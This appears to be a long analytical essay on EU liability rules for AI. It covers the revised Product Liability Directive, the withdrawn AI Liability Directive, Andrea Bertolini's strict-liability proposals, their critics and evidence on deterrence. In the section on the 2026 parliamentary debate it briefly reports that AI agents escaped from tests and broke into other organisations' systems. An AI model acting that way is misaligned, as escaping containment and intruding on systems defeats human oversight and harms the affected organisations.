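Bertolini now thinks the new tools could make matters worse. A producer could give a claimant so many documents that the claimant would have to pay experts to read them. Judges also have little guidance on what counts as "excessive" difficulty, so a generous judge could hold a producer liable on little more than proof of damage, while a cautious one could reject the same claim. Bertolini would accept very strict liability if a legislator chose it openly, because companies could then insure against it, but he objects to companies having to guess which kind of judge they will get.

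Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products that go on sale after that date. Austria looked certain to be late, as Januschewsky reported on 4 December that consultation on its draft law had ended on 12 November and the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. A victim cannot normally sue a company on the basis of a directive alone, so citizens are largely left with the old rules when their government is late, which supports Bertolini's preference for regulations.

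Italy's position was unclear in early December. The directive may matter less there because Italian courts can apply article 2050 of the civil code, a rule on dangerous activities. Bertolini describes this rule as stricter and easier for claimants than the 1985 directive.

### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission had planned a companion to the revised directive. On 28 September 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims who sued under national fault-based rules. It had two procedural tools:

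- **Disclosure.** A court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system to hand over evidence, provided that the claimant had a plausible case and had already tried to get the evidence from the defendant. If the defendant refused, the court would presume that it had broken the duty of care in question.
- **A presumption of causation.** Once the claimant had established fault, the court could presume that the fault had influenced what the AI system did. The claimant still had to prove that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the damage.

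The proposal was further from the Pisa approach than Parliament's 2020 resolution. It did not impose liability without fault, name a single defendant or require insurance.

The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive because it expected no agreement on a final text. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, added that the EU needed to simplify its digital rules before presenting new ones. The European Parliament's page *AI liability directive* dates the official notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025.

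Parliament was divided. Axel Voss, again the rapporteur, wanted to keep working on the proposed directive, and the Legal Affairs Committee had planned to vote on it in January 2026. But in May 2025 the Internal Market Committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to recommend rejecting it.

### Bertolini's "great reversal"

Bertolini's second study, requested by the Legal Affairs Committee, came out on 24 July 2025, about ten weeks before the formal withdrawal. Bertolini argues that EU policy went through a "great reversal". In 2017 Parliament wanted binding rules on liability and voluntary rules on ethics. The Commission's advisers took the same approach until 2019, with one group writing ethics guidelines and another studying liability. After Ursula von der Leyen became Commission president that December, the voluntary principles became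 binding duties in the AI Act, and the Commission dropped its proposed liability law.

The account is accurate about the outcome, but the history was less simple than Parliament wanting liability first and the Commission then changing course. On the day in October 2020 that Parliament adopted the liability resolution, it adopted another in which it called for binding advance duties for high-risk AI. The Commission had never committed itself to strict liability for AI, and in 2018 it still considered the 1985 directive adequate.

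Bertolini also argues that the reversal was a bad deal for business. He cites estimates that complying with the AI Act costs a company 400,000 euros at first and between 20,000 and 100,000 euros a year afterwards, whereas liability makes a company pay only for harm it causes. These estimates date from 2021 and 2022, before the Act took its final form. The comparison also leaves out that strict liability would shift losses from victims and their insurers to companies. Bertolini thinks companies should bear those losses, but they would still be a new cost.

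### Why he thinks product liability fails victims

Bertolini repeats much of the diagnosis from his 2020 study, but adds evidence that liability does little to make products safer. Courts in 25 EU countries heard only 798 product liability cases between 2000 and 2016, while American courts hear tens of thousands a year. He doubts that European products are safer by enough to explain the gap, and concludes that the number of lawsuits has little to do with safety. He also reports that Congress exempted American makers of small aircraft from product liability in the 1990s, and that the number of accidents had not changed twenty years later. This is weak evidence that liability has no effect on how companies design products, because the exemption covers only aircraft more than 18 years old and makers could still be sued over new designs.

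His examples of uncompensated victims are more convincing. In a 2016 Italian case, a defective camper van worth more than 70,000 euros caught fire. The court held that the owner could claim under product liability for the belongings inside but not for the van, because the rules exclude damage to the defective product itself. The revised directive keeps that exclusion. If an automated car drives into a guard rail, its owner cannot use the directive to claim for the car, even though it may be the most valuable thing damaged.

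The directive does not cover purely financial losses either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money. Bertolini once imagined legal personality for advisory software. A client who lost money through such software could therefore get little help from the directive.

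Bertolini also argues that the directive covers unsafe products but not products that perform badly. On his reading, it covers a scanner that short-circuits and burns a patient, but not a program that misses a tumour on the scan. The distinction is less clear than he suggests. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice allowed courts to treat implanted defibrillators as defective because devices of the same model had an abnormal risk of failure. A defibrillator that doesn't deliver a needed shock has also performed badly, and courts could apply the same reasoning to the missed tumour. Bertolini accepts that they might, but does not want victims to depend on it.

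### Four options

When he wrote, Parliament could still try to save or change the AI Liability Directive. Bertolini compared four options, which he ranked as follows, from best to worst:

1. **Turn it into a strict liability law for high-risk AI.** A single operator would pay regardless of fault. The only defence would be force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event beyond the operator's control. Victims could also claim for damage to the AI system itself, and the operator could recover money from its suppliers. He would prefer a regulation to a directive.
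2. **Add a specific fault-based rule for high-risk AI.** A court would judge fault by objective standards in line with the AI Act, so that companies knew in advance what to do.
3. **Withdraw it.** Member states would go their own ways, as Germany had with automated driving.
4. **Keep it unchanged.**

His first choice keeps more of the Pisa approach to liability than of the application-specific approach, because it relies on the AI Act's high-risk categories. In 2020 he had objected to the general idea of sorting AI systems by risk. His first choice is also less clear about the single entry point than it first appears. He suggests that the law could replace "operator" with the AI Act's "provider" and "deployer", and says one could always tell which of them was liable for a particular operation. That claim is hard to reconcile with his own account of cars in which a person and a machine share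 the driving.

He claims that experts agreed completely on the need for strict liability, but only four of the six reports in his table recommended a separate strict liability rule, and one of the four was his own. The other two did not address the question.

The unchanged proposal offered victims some help, but Bertolini argues that the help was nearly worthless, which helps explain why the proposal ranks below withdrawal. For example, a partly automated car might leave the road on a bend and hit a parked vehicle because the software failed, or because the driver switched it off or ignored a warning. To use the presumption of causation, the owner of the parked vehicle would first have to prove that the AI system's output caused the crash. That is easy if "the AI system" means the whole car, but if it means only the driving software, the owner must prove most of what the presumption was meant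 to spare them from proving.

He also thought that the proposal would have disturbed national law. In a malpractice claim, a court normally asks what it could expect of the particular doctor in the circumstances. Under the proposal, it might instead have asked whether a doctor who used a diagnostic program had followed the program's instructions. Judges would have had to combine the two tests, and would have done so differently in different countries. Many would have gone back to national rules, leaving Europe as fragmented as if the EU had done nothing. Having an EU law in place would also have made it harder to pass a better one.

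The ranking depends on this last point, which is open to doubt. The proposal would have required the Commission to consider strict liability for the operators of some AI systems in a review five years after the transposition deadline. A weak directive might have delayed the law Bertolini wanted, but it would also have put that law on the Commission's agenda, whereas withdrawing the proposal left no commitment to consider it.

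The Commission chose his third option. National rules have also begun to appear, as he predicted. In September 2025, Italy passed an AI law that authorises the government to write rules on the burden of proof for people harmed by AI.

### The debate in 2026

Parliament returned to liability in a plenary debate in October 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Virkkunen had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin a week earlier, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Neither of them addressed compensation, for which the Act has no rule.

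The new demands differ from Bertolini's. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger and said the manufacturer should pay. She also wants the law to cover the development and testing of AI. Bertolini was mainly concerned with everyday accidents, and the party he would hold liable need not be the manufacturer.

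## What do other European legal scholars object to?

The expert group that advised the Commission on liability in 2019 included Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna and Bernhard Koch of the University of Innsbruck, both leading specialists in accident law. The group sorted technologies into two general risk categories, whereas the Pisa lawyers wanted separate classes of application. Its report was not a reply to Pisa, but the two designs conflict. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) attacked the group's design directly in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Francesca Episcopo was then a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Pisa.

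### General categories or separate classes

A legislator who writes a separate law for each class of technology has to notice each new one, define its class and pass a statute before accidents begin. Until the statute passes, victims must rely on the ordinary rules. A general category can cover machines that nobody foresaw when the law passed. The expert group's strict tier applied to anything that people operate in non-private places and that may typically cause significant harm, including delivery or cleaning robots above a certain weight and speed. It would therefore cover a new kind of street robot as soon as it came into use. Smart-home appliances, surgical robots and factory robots would usually fall outside this tier.

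Bertolini and Episcopo reply that the definition is circular, because the group never explained how severe or how frequent the harm must be. A doctor who used diagnostic software might learn only in court which standard of liability applied. They also doubt that the location matters, because a smart-home application could burn down a private house and kill the guests. They argue that movement matters little too, since trading and diagnostic software can do severe harm without a body. If it did matter, a mobile factory robot might face stricter rules than a fixed one, and firms would buy fixed robots whether or not they were better.

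These are good objections to the group's wording, but weaker objections to general categories themselves. A legislator can attach a list of high-risk systems, as Parliament proposed in 2020. Bertolini and Episcopo accept that a clear list would settle which systems are high-risk, though they think it would make the general definition superfluous and leave the low-risk category vague. The house fire example also supports a broader general rule at least as well as it supports a set of separate rules.

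In his 2025 study, Bertolini concedes that regulating class by class would take more time and money, though he expects narrower subjects to make each negotiation easier. He also predicts that AI will become so common that legislators will go back to regulating medicine, traffic and finance, with AI as one consideration among others.

That is plausible for activities that already have their own rules. If two companies build a diagnostic tool and a trading assistant on the same general-purpose model, medical law can cover the first and financial law the second. It helps less with the AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026, because nobody had yet put them to a use that would determine their class.

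Other scholars combine the two methods. Ebers (2024) wants sector-specific laws to complement the AI Act and so avoid inconsistency and over-regulation. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, he calls risk-based regulation, the Act's basic method, "the right approach", but finds that important provisions of the Act depart from it. He writes about AI regulation in general, not the Pisa liability proposals.

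In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu (2022) accept part of the Pisa argument on liability. They think the liability of frontend operators, such as users of automated cars, must depend on how much control they have, and that legislators can settle this only sector by sector.

Bertolini would keep the Product Liability Directive as a general rule beneath his special laws, so in practice he and his critics disagree about how good that general rule should be. His own account of the directive implies that anyone hurt by a technology without a special law would have a poor remedy, so the critics have the better argument on gaps in coverage.

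### Bertolini accepts the high-risk category

In 2020, Bertolini called distinctions based on anticipated risk "insufficient and unnecessary". Five years later he still preferred separate classes, but he accepted the AI Act's high-risk systems as the scope of a strict liability law. He did so for the sake of harmonisation and consistency with the rest of EU law, since the Act had already committed Europe to classifying AI by levels of risk.

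In the 2025 study, Bertolini repeats his earlier objection that the Act's categories reflect policy choices, not measured risk. He adds that this matters more for liability than for safety rules, since two similar systems could carry different liability merely because one is outside the high-risk category.

He therefore attaches two conditions. The first is an official procedure for certifying whether a system is high-risk. Under the Act, a provider can document its own reasons for thinking that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, and no authority has to confirm this, so a judge might have to decide the question after an accident. The second condition is that there be no separate, milder regime for all other AI. Such a regime would again cover products like the smart toothbrush, and as AI spread, it could gradually replace most national accident law.

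This was a sensible compromise for someone advising Parliament in 2025, when the AI Act was already law, but it leaves out cases he had used against the expert group. The families of the guests killed in the house fire would have no claim under his strict rule unless the smart-home application that caused it counted as high-risk.

The high-risk category also mixes two kinds of harm. In a 2022 chapter, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Wendehorst separated safety risks, such as injury and property damage, from risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and argued that liability law has to address both. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, similarly distinguishes systems that harm people even when they work properly from those that cause harm when they fail. A credit-scoring program that correctly refuses a loan leaves the applicant worse off,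 while a car that runs over a pedestrian has not worked properly. In a 2024 study for Parliament's research service, Hacker recommended replacing the proposed AI Liability Directive with a regulation on software in general, which would combine strict and fault-based liability.

Hacker's distinction is a serious problem for Bertolini's 2025 proposal, although Hacker was not writing against Pisa. The AI Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring and recruitment, and Bertolini would allow almost no defences and exclude no type of damage. A court could hold that correctly refusing someone credit or a job is not a legal injury, but it would then have to decide whether the refusal was correct. Strict liability was supposed to spare victims that kind of inquiry. Separate laws for cars and credit scoring would avoid the difficulty, so this objection favours Bertolini's older position over his newer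 one.

### One defendant or several

Most accidents with AI depend on what several parties do. If the law makes only one of them pay, the others may have less reason to be careful. Li and colleagues expect AI systems to remain less than fully autonomous for the foreseeable future, so the people who build and use them will still need incentives to prevent harm. They therefore ask which liability rule suits each party along the value chain, whereas Bertolini starts from whom the victim can most easily sue. They do not oppose the Pisa group, and they cite Bertolini and Episcopo several times, partly in support of their own points.

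Bertolini's answer is recourse, and in 2025 he described how it could work when each loss is small. A company that has paid many victims for the same fault can combine those losses into one claim against the manufacturer, even though no single victim would have found it worth suing. It can also rely on its contract with the supplier or ask for better terms next time.

This should work for repeated faults and for companies of similar strength. It is less convincing for a small clinic that uses software from a very large supplier, because the supplier may write the contract and exclude most recourse. Proof is another obstacle. The expert group warned that a party who has paid the victim may struggle to establish what went wrong, just as the victim would have. Bertolini quotes this warning in a footnote about victims' difficulties but does not return to it in his later section on recourse.

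Li and colleagues recall that consumers once had to sue the seller, who then had to claim against the next company up the chain until the claim reached the manufacturer, a process that could be "very costly and time-consuming". Bertolini's favourite precedent, the shop that replaces a faulty phone, works in much the same way. Under his proposal, however, the victim is paid before the companies begin to argue. If recourse fails, the victim is still compensated, but a careless supplier may escape the cost. The single entry point therefore protects victims well but is less reliable at making every company careful.

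Gerhard Wagner of the Humboldt University of Berlin disagrees about who the main defendant should be. He has argued since 2019 that responsibility should move towards the producer as machines become more autonomous. The user of such a machine no longer decides how it behaves, while the producer designs it, updates it and can correct a fault in every unit at once.

In 2025, Bertolini preferred to hold the operator liable, in principle "the last party entering into contact with the victim" who used the system to provide a product or service. In a footnote, Bertolini names Wagner as disagreeing that such a rule would be simple to apply, without answering him. Another footnote cites Wagner in support of applying existing legal tools to new technology.

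By Pisa's own test of who can best manage the risk, Wagner has the stronger argument about driverless cars whose software the producer controls. For drones, the operator is the better defendant because they decide where and when to fly. This again supports choosing the defendant separately for each class of technology, as Bertolini did in 2020.

He argues separately against making all possible defendants jointly liable. Lawyers often illustrate joint liability with two hunters who fire in the same direction. One bullet kills a third hunter, and nobody can tell who fired it. It seems fair to hold both liable because both did the same dangerous thing.

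Bertolini says AI accidents are usually different. If a driver with a bionic arm leaves the road, the driver may have steered badly, the arm may have misread a nerve signal, or a technician may have serviced it badly. He compares this to not knowing whether the dead hunter was shot, attacked by a wolf or hit by a falling branch. Some of the possible defendants may have had nothing to do with the accident, so ordinary joint liability does not apply to them. Holding them liable anyway would bring back the duplicated insurance he wanted to avoid.

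For this reason, victims might still have faced a dispute about causes under Parliament's 2020 scheme. But a legislator could accept the duplicated insurance in exchange for certainty. Bertolini himself moves in that direction a few pages later, where he says he would prefer to hold both the provider and the deployer liable and adds that the law could make them jointly liable.

### Does liability make products safer?

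Bertolini also responds to the worry about incentives with a more radical claim, that liability does little for safety. In 2025 he wrote that there was "not a single case" in which anyone could show that strict liability had reduced accidents. His main evidence is the American exemption for small aircraft more than 18 years old.

For this he cites *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), in which the economists Helland and Tabarrok studied how the exemption affected accidents. Their 2008 working paper gives the details. Many small aircraft fly for decades, so the exemption applied to around two thirds of the fleet as soon as the law passed in 1994. The economists compared the accident risk of older and newer aircraft before and after that date. A manufacturer cannot redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change had to come from owners and pilots.

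The working paper estimates that an aircraft's risk of an accident fell by about 11 per cent, and a second test, on aircraft that turned 18 in later years, gave almost the same figure. When the economists treated the law as if it had passed in 1987, they found no such effect. A narrower comparison of aircraft aged 17 and 19 suggested a fall of about 15 per cent, but it was not statistically significant. Tabarrok reports a final estimate of 13.6 per cent in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners retired old aircraft sooner, and pilots flew less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans.

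Bertolini therefore misreports the result when he calls the number of accidents "unaltered" after 20 years. The data in the working paper end in 2003, only nine years after the law. The study also cannot show whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer products, because its method deliberately holds the design constant.

The study does pose a problem for a policy of compensating people almost regardless of what they did, because pilots took more care once they could no longer sue, even though their own lives had always been at stake. Economists call the opposite tendency, taking less care because someone else will pay, moral hazard. It is hardly a concern for a pedestrian, who does not control the car. It matters more for the car's owner, who could claim for damage to the vehicle under Bertolini's proposal. He suggests a possible exception for victims who behave with total recklessness,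 but that would not cover lesser carelessness, such as a pilot's failure to file a flight plan.

Other research on small aircraft partly supports him. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new aircraft by 90 per cent. People kept flying older ones, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. So heavy liability can make an industry less safe. But the finding also counts against Bertolini's claim that reliable compensation encourages people to adopt new technology. He could reply that American damages are unusually high, and that a European company could insure at a predictable price.

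Bertolini also relies on Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2010 that product liability may not be worth its cost for many widely sold products. They reasoned that reputation and regulation already push manufacturers towards safety, and that lawsuits are expensive. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same journal, challenging the evidence and arguing that product liability also lets injured people hold wrongdoers to account, which a calculation of costs and benefits leaves out.

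Bertolini accepts Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about deterrence but wants more liability. They were also sceptical about compensation, because many victims already have insurance, which pays them more cheaply than a lawsuit would. A single entry point for claims would reduce legal costs, which partly answers this objection. Bertolini and Episcopo add that when public health services treat the injured, companies pass some of the cost of new technology to taxpayers. That is a good reason to make companies pay, though it depends on a view about fairness as much as on evidence.

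His example of reputation at work is Boeing, which lost heavily on the stock market after two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX. But the prospect of such losses did not prevent the design fault. Reputation also works only if the public learns what happened. The public could not miss two airliner crashes, but patients may never discover that a diagnostic program overlooked their tumours.

The wider evidence is less one-sided than Bertolini suggests. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* reviews the research and finds liability's record "mixed": it has sometimes led to new safety measures but generally fails to produce the safety gains that theory predicts. Bertolini may be right that regulation does more, but this doesn't justify his claim that liability has no effect.

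He does not need that claim. He says that economic theory favours fault-based liability for deterrence and strict liability for compensation. But in the model that Helland and Tabarrok use, a manufacturer that bears the whole cost of accidents has the right incentive to invest in safety, while users become less careful. Strict liability could therefore compensate victims and encourage safer design if the law dealt with careless users.

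### Compensation without a defendant

Emiliano Marchisio, a law lecturer at the Giustino Fortunato University in Benevento, goes further than Bertolini. *In support of "no-fault" civil liability rules for artificial intelligence* (Marchisio, 2021) argues that an AI system can cause harm even when nobody designed or built it badly. In such cases, he argues, making the producer pay prevents nothing, because there was no mistake to avoid, and it may discourage useful technology. He proposes compensating victims through a no-fault scheme and treating the problem as one of managing financial losses.

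The scheme would apply only if there was no evidence that the producer or programmer had been negligent, and if they had followed scientifically validated standards. He offers it as a general model for AI that acts with some autonomy, though he is thinking particularly of driverless cars and accepts that different uses may need different rules.

Marchisio disputes the traditional view that liability exists to deter, which Bertolini also rejects for product liability. But Marchisio thinks deterrence has worked elsewhere, and says the 1985 directive encouraged safer products. He relies mainly on the Commission's own favourable reviews of the directive, which are no stronger than Bertolini's evidence against that claim.

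They also differ about who should bear the loss when nobody was careless. Bertolini usually places it on one insured company. The advantage is that a company whose products cause more accidents will pay higher premiums, even if nobody can identify its mistake. An insurer may notice a pattern long before a court could find negligence, and the higher premium gives the company a reason to look for the cause. A fund could do the same by charging producers of dangerous products more, but a flat levy would make careful producers subsidise the rest.

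Marchisio's conditions could also bring back the delay that a no-fault scheme is meant to avoid, because somebody has to decide whether the producer was negligent and whether it followed the standards. If the victim had to wait for that decision, the scheme would be little quicker than a lawsuit. The fund could instead pay first and pursue negligent producers afterwards, and would then be the kind of single entry point that the Pisa lawyers want.
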